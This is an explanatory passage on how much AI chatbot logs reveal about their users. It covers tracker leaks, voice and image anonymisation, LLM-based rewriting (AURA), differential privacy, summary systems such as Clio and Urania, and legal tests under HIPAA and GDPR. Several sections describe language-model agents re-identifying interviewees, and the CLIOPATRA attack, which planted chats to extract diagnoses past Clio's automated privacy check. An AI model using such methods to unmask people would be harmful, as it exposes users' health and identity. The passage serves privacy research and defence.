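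Some information leaves the chat before the operator can remove anything. Many chatbot websites contain the same advertising and analytics scripts as online shops. These scripts usually report the title of the page a visitor is on, and on a chatbot site the title often summarises the conversation, such as "Pension on four days a week".

In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) tested 42 chatbot sites in May 2026, including 17 that specialise in health, law or education. They typed prepared messages and searched the outgoing traffic for the text. Of the 42 sites, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. One health chatbot passed on a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

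Most of these sites also sent trackers the user's email address. On 15 of the 21, the same company received both the email address and the title or message, though the researchers could not always see an identifier connecting the two. The legal assistant AI Lawyer sent both in a single request to Meta and ByteDance. Some sites sent a hash of the address, a fixed code calculated from it. Hashing gives little protection against a company that already has the address, because the company can calculate the same code and compare.

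The largest services are affected too. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues examined nine prominent services and found that six websites and three of eight Android apps disclosed conversation URLs, titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies. They often sent these with persistent identifiers, such as a cookie that identifies the same browser for months.

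A conversation's web address can reveal as much as its text if anyone with the link can open it. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026), drawing on the group's earlier findings, reports that Grok and Perplexity sent links with weak access control to trackers. The researchers had evidence that trackers received these links, but not that anyone opened them.

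These results are limited to the weeks and settings tested. Bekos and colleagues ran their tests from the eastern United States and accepted all cookies. ChatGPT and Grok had removed the relevant trackers before a follow-up experiment. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested 20 chatbots in *Tracking Conversations* and found that private chat modes substantially reduced tracking.

If the operator later strips its copy of the pharmacist's log, the tracker's copy remains unchanged and may already be linked to her email address. The tracker's copy also makes the stripped log easier to identify. If the released log keeps the conversation's title, identification code or exact time, the tracking company can match it to an entry in its own records and attach her name to all 200 messages without using a model or a web search.

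An operator can check for this by typing an unusual phrase into its own site and searching the outgoing traffic for the phrase, the title and the account's email address, in plain and hashed forms. The test should also include switching between conversations, because Bekos and colleagues examined nine sites more closely and found that six leaked when the user sent a message and all nine leaked when the user reopened an earlier chat.

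### Voice

A voice recording contains a voiceprint, the combination of features that speaker-recognition software uses to tell people apart. The voiceprint is a direct identifier for anyone who has another recording of the same person, such as a voicemail greeting. Speaker anonymisation replaces the voice with a different one and keeps the words.

Researchers test it as a contest between a user and an attacker, as *Listen to the Features* (2026) describes:

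1. The user anonymises some recordings.
2. The attacker gets the same anonymisation software, runs it on a large collection of other people's speech, and trains a speaker recogniser on the results.
3. The attacker compares the user's recordings with samples from known speakers and scores how similar they are.

Step 2 matters because a recogniser trained only on ordinary voices may fail on altered ones and make the software look better than it is.

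The result is an **equal error rate**, the error rate at the threshold where the attacker wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. An attacker that only guesses scores 50%. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) reports that in a 2024 competition, the rate was 4.6% for unaltered speech. Twenty-one of the submitted systems raised it to at least 20%, and the best came close to 50%.

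An error rate of 20% still lets an attacker narrow a list of candidates considerably. Suppose someone has voice samples from all 58 pharmacists expected in Calderwick. At that threshold, the attacker would have an 80% chance of keeping the right person and would wrongly keep about 11 of the other 57, which cuts the list to about 12 names. With unaltered speech, fewer than three wrong names would remain. A single extra detail, such as the twins, could then be enough to identify the pharmacist.

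The 2024 scores may also look better than they would today, because the 2026 competition uses a stronger attacker, trained on a large amount of converted speech. *LiveAnon* (2026) warns that the two years' results are not directly comparable. The scores are also averages. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) found that few speakers are consistently easy or hard to identify, because the risk to each depends strongly on the software and the attack. An operator therefore can't find the most exposed voices once and leave them out.

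None of these scores measures what a listener can infer about an unnamed speaker. The 2024 competition rewarded systems for preserving emotion, so a successful one would keep the distress in the pharmacist's voice when she asks about Tuesday mornings. A system could also score well on hiding identity and still leave her accent, her approximate age or a persistent cough audible. A tester can measure these inferences the same way as for text, using recordings of people whose age, origin and health are known.

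### Images and screenshots

A photo can identify someone through the file as well as the picture. Phones often save the time, phone model and GPS position in the image file as metadata. Software can easily delete all of this metadata, so it is the simplest part of an image to clean. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a set of software tasks based on real client jobs, inspected media metadata before release, while *SWE-chat* avoided the problem by not collecting attached images.

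The picture itself is harder to de-identify. A face is a direct identifier for anyone who knows the person or has face-recognition software and a collection of named photos. Blurring the face can still leave identifying details, such as a hospital lanyard, the street outside or people in the background. Thees and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues (2026) showing that models that reason about images can infer where someone took a selfie, which may be the person's home.

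Suppose the pharmacist uploads a photo of the birthday cake and asks how to fix the icing. The operator deletes the GPS position and blurs the twins' faces. The picture could still show two candles, each shaped like a five, a school jumper with a crest, and a church tower through the window. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, could use the crest to find the school and the candles to work out the twins' age, neither of which she mentioned in her question.

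A screenshot of the rota contains names that a filter for typed text alone will miss. It may also show an account photo, other open tabs and the time. Software has to recognise the text in a screenshot before redacting it, and may leave any line it misreads unredacted.

An operator can test images as it tests text, using pictures whose locations and owners are known. The fair baseline is the model's guesses from the text of the conversation alone. If the text already mentions the town of Calderwick, a picture of its church doesn't help identify the town, but it may reveal the street.

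### Transcripts and captions

An operator can avoid some of these risks by releasing a transcript instead of a recording, because a transcript contains no voiceprint, pitch or cough. The 2024 competition supports this, since the best system, which came close to 50%, turned speech into text and then had a synthetic voice read it out.

The transcript still keeps everything the person said. *Content Leakage in LibriSpeech and Its Impact on the Privacy Evaluation* (2026) addresses the possibility that an attacker recognises speakers by their words after their voices have been changed. A transcript of the pharmacist's spoken questions would still mention chemotherapy orders, and she may use more dialect when speaking than when typing. Speech recognition can also make redaction harder. If it transcribes "Morag" as "more ag", a name filter will probably miss the name, but a colleague will still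 recognise it.

Captions involve a similar trade-off. The caption "A birthday cake with cracked icing" leaves out the faces, the crest and the church tower but keeps everything the assistant needed to answer the question. But a model asked to describe the photo in full might write "a woman in her late thirties in a hospital uniform, with twins in St Bride's school jumpers". This caption omits the faces but states in searchable text what a viewer would have had to work out from the photo. A short caption written for a particular purpose is much safer than a complete one, provided that the operator also withholds the original picture.

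## Choosing a stronger treatment and measuring its cost

If stripped logs still reveal too much, an operator can rewrite the text, add random noise, publish summaries instead of conversations, invent conversations that resemble the real ones, let fewer people read the logs, or delete them sooner. Each of these limits what honest readers can learn as well as what attackers can. A researcher studying how health workers use assistants needs to know that a chat's author is a pharmacist, but the same detail narrows an attacker's search from Calderwick's 60,000 people to about 58. So the operator has to measure how much a treatment reduces what attackers learn and what intended readers learn.

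### Rewriting with an attacker in the loop

Redaction tools search for types of words, such as names and dates. **Adversarial anonymisation** searches for whatever allows a model to guess. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. It works as a loop:

1. One model reads the text, guesses the author's attributes and explains which words led to each guess.
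2. Another model receives the guesses and rewrites those passages in vaguer terms.
3. The guessing model tries again, seeing only the new text.
4. The loop ends when it can't guess anything more, or after a fixed number of rounds.

In the pharmacist's February message, the first round might change "aseptic unit" to "our unit" and "chemo orders" to "orders". The second might flag "ward managers" because it still points to a hospital.

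Much of the protection comes from the guesses. Five rounds of anonymising by GPT-4 without them protected authors less than two rounds with them. The rewritten texts were also easier to read than text redacted with Microsoft's Azure tool, and they kept more of the meaning. Fifty people rated samples from 1 to 5 on both measures. When the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the rewritten texts scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for the redacted texts. Each round cost up to 3.5 cents per comment. At that price, three rounds on the pharmacist's 200 messages would cost about $21, though cheaper models came close to GPT-4's results.

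The operator still has to give the loop a list of attributes to hide. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 anonymisation tools on artificial texts based on US census records. It counted a person as re-identified if an attacker recovered a direct identifier, or details that fewer than five Americans were likely to share. The loop reduced this risk greatly when it had the exact list of attributes in the text, but less when the list was generic or contained errors. Samarati and Sweeney's method for tables also depended on a correct list.

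### AURA

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tried to fix this by drawing up a new list for each text. Their system, AURA, works in five steps:

1. A model with web search starts from eight standard attributes, such as age, location and job, and adds any other details that could help someone find this particular author. For the pharmacist, it might add the twins' birthday and the number 14 bus.
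2. A model summarises what a researcher would want to keep, such as opinions, experiences and ways of working.
3. AURA runs the adversarial loop and compares the result with the original. Every passage that the loop changed becomes a numbered blank, and the rest of the original stays as it was.
4. A model fills the blanks in several different ways.
5. One model attacks each version, and another scores how much useful content it has lost. AURA rejects versions that are still too specific, then picks the one that leaks least. It considers lost content only to break ties.

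The researchers tested AURA on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews, chosen because an earlier attack had traced each one to a person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. They then used three models with web search to try to name the interviewees from the treated text.

To measure usefulness, the researchers listed 340 facts about the interviewees and 732 facts about what they had said, and combined them into 4,758 pairs. A pair might link someone's profession to their reason for distrusting AI. The last column shows the share of pairs that a model could still recover.

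| Treatment | Interviewees named, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (redaction) | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One request to a model, with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One request to a model, with minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier adversarial anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, eight standard attributes only (GPT-4.1) | 8–14 | 72.7% |
| AURA, adaptive list | 0–7 | 72–76% |

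The ranges cover the three attackers and, for adaptive AURA, different models doing the rewriting. (One variant that dropped the eight standard attributes kept slightly less, 69.4%.)

With the same model and the same eight attributes, AURA and the earlier anonymiser left almost equal numbers of people exposed, but AURA kept 6.4 percentage points more of the useful information. The size of that gain is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 12.7 points. Filling in blanks therefore seems to preserve more information for the researcher. The lower naming counts came from the adaptive list, so looking for unusual details seems to protect interviewees.

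Most of the lost information was about the speakers. The eight-attribute version kept 95% of the facts about what people said but only 75% of the facts about who they were. This treatment would have little effect on a study of what users complain about, but it might make it impossible to compare pharmacists with nurses.

All 53 interviews were already vulnerable, so the 26 to 40 successes after redaction don't show that attackers could name half of all users. A result of 0 out of 53 is compatible with a true rate as high as 5.5%. AURA offers no formal guarantee, and a model released next year may find clues that this year's attackers missed.

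### False details

AgentDoxx is a set of artificial interviews whose subjects the testers know, so they can run a similar test on it and check the answers with certainty. Wen and Li applied several treatments to 143 of these interviews and ran 12 attackers on each version.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average success of 12 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Masking names, places and similar entities | 0.42% | 62.0% |
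| Masking, then paraphrasing | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Redacting passages that a trained model marks as risky | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

The averages include weak attackers, but someone attacking a public release can choose the strongest model available. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the 143 interviews after masking, and on 69% (99 interviews) with false details. Some models identified contradictions between the false details and the rest of the interview, attributed them to transcription errors, and still named the right person.

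The share of characters changed greatly understates the harm false details can do. If the operator turned the pharmacist into a physiotherapist in another town, the log would look intact, and a researcher would count one physiotherapist too many. The invented details might also match a real physiotherapist, who could then be blamed for everything in the log.

The tests of AURA and AgentDoxx both measure naming (question B), so question A needs its own results.

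### What readers can still infer after rewriting

Staab and colleagues measured attribute inference on 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the labelled attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after redaction with Azure. It guessed 45.3% correctly after three rounds of adversarial anonymisation and 41.6% after five.

Precise facts were the easiest to hide. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time, compared with 24.6% after redaction, but it still named the right country in 46.1% of cases. Hiding the city makes the author much harder to find but does little to keep their country private.

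Some guesses also remained possible because they depended on the topic. One writer discussed shades of lipstick, and the model guessed that she was a woman even after the loop had removed every direct reference to her sex. Rewriting can't prevent that guess without changing what the message is about.

Shen and colleagues compared the loop with their own method, IntentAnony, which keeps the details that a writer needs to make their point and hides the others. On Reddit comments, an attacking model guessed these shares of attributes correctly:

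| Attribute | Original | Redaction (Azure) | Adversarial anonymisation | IntentAnony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 59.3% | 10.2% | 16.3% | 9.8% |
| Occupation | 57.4% | 34.7% | 23.1% | 20.4% |
| Education | 76.5% | 64.3% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| Gender | 89.0% | 78.7% | 74.8% | 73.2% |
| Income | 73.6% | 75.5% | 67.9% | 74.5% |
| Overall | 65.0% | 41.1% | 36.5% | 35.3% |

None of the treatments did much to hide income. That may be because people reveal spending habits and money worries throughout their writing, or because most of the writers were in one income band, which the model would have guessed anyway. The comparison doesn't include a baseline of guesses made without the text, so it can't separate these explanations. On a second, artificial dataset, the loop hid more than IntentAnony (33.4% of guesses were right, compared with 41.0%) but scored much lower on usefulness (0.72 compared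 with 0.92).

A loop that protects the author can also leave other people exposed. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model could still infer about each of 1,712 people in 675 court judgments and artificial online texts after treatment. When the treatment focused on one person, the others were substantially more exposed. In the pharmacist's log, the others include the twins and her manager Morag. Masking over 90% of identifying passages sometimes protected only 33% of the personal facts, so the share of passages masked is a poor substitute for testing what a reader can infer.

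### Differential privacy

Every rewriting test covers only the attackers that someone tried. **Differential privacy** adds randomness to whatever the operator releases, which limits what any attacker could learn from one person's data, even with models that don't exist yet.

Take any dataset D, and let D′ be the same dataset with one record replaced by any other. A release method satisfies ε-differential privacy, in its replace-one form, if for every possible result

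Pr(result from D) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result from D′)

A small ε (epsilon) means the two datasets produce almost the same results, so the result reveals little about any one record. Suppose 12 users in a dataset asked about pensions, including the pharmacist. Without her question, the count would be 11. The operator adds a random whole number, usually close to zero, to the count before publishing it. With the standard noise for ε = 1, the chance of publishing "12" is 46% if she asked and 17% if she didn't. The ratio between these chances is e, or about 2.7, which is the largest that ε = 1 allows.

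The published count will be within 3 of the true count about 97% of the time. An error of 3 matters for a count of 12 but not for a count of 12,000, which is why differential privacy works best for statistics about large groups.

The limit on probabilities also limits how far a reader's belief can move. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the pharmacist is having weekly hospital treatment. The odds are 1 to 9, and the release can multiply them by at most e^ε:

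| ε | Highest belief after the release, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

These are upper bounds, and a real attack may achieve much less. But at ε = 10 the bound is too weak to rule out an attacker becoming nearly certain, so a company that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε has promised very little.

The limit also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the add-or-remove form, in which D′ has one record more or fewer than D. Replacing a record takes one removal and one addition, so the limit on guessing a fact in her record must be calculated with 2ε. A release with ε = 1 in this form could raise the reader's belief from 10% to 45%, rather than 23%. Many systems, including Urania, also allow the inequality to fail by a small extra probability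 δ.

Two properties make the guarantee practical. If the operator publishes several results about the same records, the epsilons add up, so ten releases at ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 10. A reader also cannot weaken the guarantee by analyzing a result afterwards, whatever model or outside list they use.

Differential privacy doesn't guarantee that readers will learn nothing about the pharmacist. Published figures might show that most people who ask for the same morning off for 12 weeks are having medical treatment, and her manager could apply that pattern to her even if she had never used the assistant. Differential privacy is designed to allow such population-level inferences, just as a study linking smoking to cancer allows inferences about smokers who weren't in it. The guarantee for one record also doesn't cover facts about her in other people's records, such as her partner's chats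 if they mention the treatment too.

### Noise in every word

DP-MLM applies differential privacy to text. It replaces each token with a random choice from a language model's suggestions, and each token has its own ε. In the test on 53 interviews, attackers named nobody at ε = 10 per token, but none of the useful information survived. At ε = 140, they named 4 to 10 people, and 59.3% of the useful information survived. Adaptive AURA preserved more useful information, and attackers generally named fewer people.

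An epsilon of 10 permits a lot for a single fact but very little for a choice among a whole vocabulary. Suppose the method can choose from 50,000 words. The guarantee allows an output word to be at most e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely when it was the original word as when some other word was. Even the best possible method could therefore keep the original word only about

22,000 / (22,000 + 50,000) ≈ 31%

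of the time. DP-MLM falls well short of such ceilings, since at ε = 140 the ceiling is practically 100% and it still lost two-fifths of the information.

The epsilons also add up across a text. For an interview of 1,000 tokens, ε = 10 per token gives a total of up to 10,000, which guarantees almost no privacy for the interview as a whole. The attackers failed because the text had become useless, and the formal guarantee had little to do with it.

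### Releasing only summaries

If the recipient wants to know how people use an assistant, the operator can release a description of the conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Anthropic's system for this, originally called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, has a model summarise each chat without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and drops groups that are too small. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final one checks the descriptions for private information. *Clio* (2024) reports that the system recovered the mix of topics in an artificial dataset with 94% accuracy, and that an audit of 5,000 conversations found no private information in the groups.

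Liu and colleagues point out that Clio's protection loosely resembles k-anonymity and depends on models following their instructions. It can also fail in the same way as the staff file, because if a group's description mentioned depression, it would expose anyone known to be in that group.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio by planting chats in its data. The targets were 100 artificial medical chats mixed with 1,000 real conversations, and the attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. Depending on which models ran the copy, the attack gave a confident answer about the disease for 17% to 65% of the targets, and at least 98% of those answers were right. An attacker who guessed for every target without seeing Clio's summaries was right 22% of the time. Clio's privacy check flagged none of the 163 leaks the researchers tested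 it on.

When Claude models ran the copy with 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack worked on only 2 of 100 target chats, but the answers were right both times.

Anthropic considers such planting impractical. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that an attacker wouldn't know a study's questions or sampling period in advance, and that planted chats would have to survive random sampling and human review. Sampling does protect people. If a study uses one conversation in 1,000, any particular chat of the pharmacist's has a 99.9% chance of being left out, however many chats the attacker plants. But the attack shows that the automatic check is unreliable, so the check shouldn't count as a separate layer of protection.

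Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to attack the summaries from three studies. The researchers re-identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. This doesn't contradict the CLIOPATRA result, because they worked from published summaries and didn't plant chats. Anthropic's definition of a privacy harm, like that of differential privacy, excludes population-level inference about anonymous users.

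Google's Urania replaces Clio's informal protections with differential privacy:

1. Software finds the centres of the groups with a differentially private method.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that appear too small.
3. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list, and software adds noise to the keyword counts.
4. Another model describes each group from its most common keywords, without seeing any of the chats.

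At the weakest privacy setting, where the epsilons of all the steps add up to about 17, Urania covered 72% of the topics that a non-private version found. At the strongest, with a total of about 5, it covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting doesn't give a strong worst-case guarantee, because a total of 5 in the add-or-remove form still allows a reader's belief in a fact to rise from 10% to over 99.9%.

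Urania's remaining summaries were no worse than the non-private ones. Model graders preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, although both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when graded separately. Urania therefore mainly loses unusual topics, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find. *SHIP* (2026), which describes a later system, notes that earlier methods are also limited because they mostly publish each attribute separately. A reader might see how many users are pharmacists and how many ask about pensions, but not how many pharmacists ask about pensions.

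Even with these weak settings, the noise helped against planted chats. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania at ε = 25, 15% to 51% of their confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio in the same test. At ε = 50, 58% to 100% were right.

Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation separately. If the pharmacist's messages form 50 conversations, a release at ε = 1 per conversation could allow up to ε = 50 for everything she wrote. Google has since used Urania on real prompts about images. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), which reports that work, states that the summaries will not contain private details even if the keywords do. This claim goes further than the guarantee, which only limits the effect of one conversation and so gives less protection to a detail she mentions in dozens of them.

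### Invented conversations

An operator can also train or prompt a model to write artificial conversations that resemble the real ones, and release those. These can still reveal private information if they copy the originals too closely. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) compares several methods using membership inference, a test of whether an attacker can tell if a particular text was among the originals. A score of 50 means the attacker does no better than chance. One method that rewrote each text closely scored 78 on one version of the test and 64 on another, while the paper's own method scored between 50 and 54.

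Training the model with differential privacy limits such leaks but makes the text worse. In the same comparison, posts from a model trained this way were largely incoherent at ε = 4 and below. *ContinuousBench* (2026) tested whether another model could learn facts from artificial text. That model learned many facts from ordinary artificial text but far fewer from differentially private text, even at ε = 100, which provides practically no privacy guarantee. This loss matters less for tasks such as sorting messages by topic or mood, which depend more on general patterns than on particular facts.

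The safest artificial conversations are generated without real logs. The simulated users in the mental health test by Wang and colleagues disclosed about as much overall as real counselling clients, but they overstated symptoms and had fewer emotional ups and downs. Such conversations are good for testing whether a privacy filter works, but they can't show how often real users need it.

### Fewer readers and less time

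Controlled access leaves the logs unchanged and restricts who can use them and how. In a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without reading any. They wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received only the grouped answers. Anthropic's staff reviewed every group description before the teams saw them, and redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them in each study.

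The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. A badly worded question could also produce misleading categories, and nobody could read the original conversations to check. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the chats, but some questions that worked there failed on conversations with Claude, whose users do less casual and creative writing.

Some studies need the actual wording, so the operator might let approved researchers read logs on its own computers, without web access. The researchers could still infer whatever the text reveals, and one of them might recognise a colleague. The operator could also instruct the models on those computers not to identify anyone. In the AgentDoxx test, that instruction reduced average success from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than any change to the text. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already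 found it in its searches. An attacker with a copy of the log can also leave the instruction out.

Deleting messages sooner leaves less to read. If the operator deleted messages after 60 days, then on 13 September only the pension question would remain of the pharmacist's five messages. The log would no longer mention the twins, the bus or the Tuesday mornings, but it would still reveal her pay band. The operator would also have to delete any memory summary that repeated the older details.

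How much deleting old messages helps depends on the attribute. When Zaman and Garimella gave their model only the first 5% of each ChatGPT history, it guessed gender almost as well as it did from the whole history. An attribute that shows in everything someone writes will still show in the last 60 days of messages, but a birthday or an illness mentioned once disappears when that message is deleted. Their test used the beginning of each history, while retention limits keep the end, so an operator would need to repeat it on recent messages. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that other people already hold.

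### Matching the treatment to the use

| Use of the logs | Treatment | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Counting common topics | Counts with differential privacy | Rare topics and small groups |
| Finding unexpected patterns | Summaries, with a person checking each one | The wording, and any formal guarantee |
| Studying how conversations unfold | Researchers' questions, run by the operator | Speed, and the ability to check answers against the chats |
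| Close reading or quotation | Rewriting in the style of AURA, plus controlled access | Much of the detail about who is speaking |
| Testing software | Conversations invented without using any logs | A realistic mix of users and topics |
| Fixing a fault that one user reported | The original chat, for a few staff and a short time | The chance to study it later |

None of these treatments suits a company that wants to train a model on the facts in its logs. Ordinary synthetic text can reproduce personal facts along with the useful ones, and differentially private text loses most of both.

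A general usefulness score can be too high or too low for a particular use, so an operator should measure how much the treatment changes the answer to the recipient's question. Suppose a health researcher asks what share of hospital staff want to work fewer days. The operator can answer this from 500 original logs, then from the treated versions. If the answers are 12% and 11%, the treated logs are almost as useful to this researcher as the originals, even if the treatment removed every mention of a town, child or bus route. If the treated logs no longer show who works in a hospital, the researcher needs a count from the operator instead of the text.

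## Deciding whether a stripped log may be kept or handed over

An operator that has measured how much its logs reveal still has to decide whether that is too much. The law sets some thresholds, mostly for question B, whether somebody can identify the author. Question A, what a reader can infer about her, usually matters only after a log fails the test for B, or when a judge weighs privacy against something else.

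### Eighteen identifiers or an expert

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It usually doesn't cover general chatbot companies, but its rules contain the best-known American definition of "de-identified". Data can meet that definition in two ways.

The first, called Safe Harbor, is to remove 18 types of identifier, including names, email and IP addresses, account numbers, voiceprints and full-face photographs. Every place smaller than a state and every date about a person that is more exact than a year must also go, though the first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The same applies to identifiers of the person's relatives, employers and household members. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining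 information could identify someone.

This removes more than stripping does. If an American hospital treated the pharmacist's log this way, it would delete Calderwick and the twins' birthday, the two details that narrowed the candidates most. The aseptic unit, the pay band and the Tuesday mornings would stay, and no item on the list covers what a reader could infer from them.

Safe Harbor's actual-knowledge condition adds little. Under the US health department's 2012 guidance, an organisation has actual knowledge if it leaves in the occupation "former president of the State University", but not merely because it has read studies of re-identification. A hospital could therefore know about all the experiments with AI agents and still use Safe Harbor.

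The second route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical training concludes that there is only a "very small" risk that an expected recipient could identify anyone, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information, and documents the analysis. "Very small" has no numerical definition. Expert determination suits chat logs better than a fixed list does, because the expert has to consider who will receive the log and can run an agent against it. But it too covers only whether people can be identified, so the hospital's staff file could pass even though everyone in the pharmacy group had depression.

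### Means reasonably likely to be used

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU, applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, which explains how to read this definition, the operator should consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used", by itself or by another person, to identify someone. That likelihood depends on cost, time and available technology. In 2016 the EU Court of Justice added that a method doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort.

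The cost of an attack is therefore legal evidence. If an AI agent can try to identify the person who wrote a log for a few dollars, the effort is hard to call disproportionate, at least when that person has some public profile. Britain's privacy regulator recommends a "motivated intruder" test, in which a competent person without special skills tries to identify people using public sources. An operator that runs this test without an AI agent is now testing against an intruder with worse tools than most would have.

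Under European law, a person can also be identified without being named. Recital 26 mentions singling out as one means of identification, so an advertiser that can pick out the pharmacist's device and treat her differently may have identified her.

Once a person is identifiable, the GDPR also covers inferences about them. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules for sensitive data applied. In 2024 it treated customers' orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the buyer might not be the patient. On that reasoning, the pharmacist's request for 12 Tuesday mornings off could well count as health data, although she never gave the reason.

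If the log is truly anonymous, however, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, and so doesn't limit what a company infers from it. The law covers attribute inference only when the data relate to an identifiable person, a condition Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted to change.

### Three criteria from 2014

The most direct European test of inference comes from guidance. In 2014 a working party of the EU's data protection authorities set out three questions for judging anonymisation:

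1. Can someone still single out an individual's records?
2. Can someone link records about the same person, within a dataset or between two?
3. Can someone deduce an attribute, "with significant probability", from other attributes?

The pharmacist's log fails all three tests. The twins' birthday singles her out, the ward managers' copies of her February email link the log to her, and a reader can deduce her job. The working party judged that k-anonymity solves only the first of these problems.

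The third question is too strict if taken literally, because even the smoking studies would fail it. The working party calls for a thorough assessment of the identification risk when data fail one of the criteria, so failing doesn't automatically rule the data out. That assessment leads back to question B.

### One file, two recipients

The working party held that a copy with the names removed remained personal data for everyone as long as the operator kept the original records. The Court of Justice moved away from that position in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025.

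The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments.

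Three of the court's conclusions matter for chat logs:

- A comment that expresses someone's personal opinion relates to that person. Much of what people type to an assistant would meet this condition easily.
- Coded data are not personal data for every recipient. They may be personal for the holder of the key and not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone.
- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the original collector's position. The SRB therefore had to mention Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify the commenters.

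So the pharmacist's stripped log could be personal data for her hospital and not for a distant laboratory. But Deloitte's obstacle was a missing key, and a chat log can identify its author without one. A recipient with the text and a search agent may be able to work out who wrote it. An operator that keeps the account records can also link its own stripped copy back to the user, so it can't treat that copy as anonymous just because another team holds it. The operator needs a lawful purpose and a time limit for keeping the copy.

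The rules were also under review. The European Data Protection Board, the working party's successor, consulted on guidelines for coded data in January 2025. That December, when it gathered comments on the SRB judgment, it was still preparing guidelines on anonymisation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a recipient-based test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not become personal for a company merely because a later recipient could identify the person. In February 2026 the Board and the EDPS urged legislators to reject this change. Anyone relying on the 2014 criteria or the definition should check for a newer text.

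| Test | Naming | Attribute inference |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Safe Harbor | Yes, through a fixed list and actual knowledge | No |
| HIPAA expert determination | Yes, for expected recipients | No |
| GDPR, Recital 26 | Yes, including singling out | Only if the person is identifiable |
| 2014 criteria | Yes, through singling out and linking | Yes, though failure leads to a further assessment |
| *EDPS v SRB* | Yes, from each holder's position | Only if the person is identifiable to that holder |
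| US civil discovery | A judge weighs it | A judge weighs it |

### Twenty million ChatGPT logs

The last row of the table gives the test that governed the largest known transfer of chat logs. When one side in an American lawsuit demands the other's records, the judge decides whether they are relevant and whether producing them is proportionate to the needs of the case. The judge weighs privacy in that decision, but the records don't have to meet any threshold of identifiability.

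The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other publishers joined. They wanted logs that would show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

In October 2025 it emerged that the two sides understood this offer differently. The publishers expected the entire sample, but OpenAI planned to search it and hand over only conversations related to the publishers' work. The publishers estimated that these would make up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations.

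On 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes her statement that OpenAI had not explained why two protections were inadequate: the protective order, which restricts how the parties may use each other's evidence, and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification".

OpenAI raised objections about both inference and naming. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) told the judge that its process was not designed to remove details that are private but don't directly identify anyone, such as medical or financial information. It also denied that the process was "anonymization", the publishers' word for it. In an objection ten days later, OpenAI (2025) cited the AOL case and pointed out that the reporters who found Thelma Arnold worked for the New York Times.

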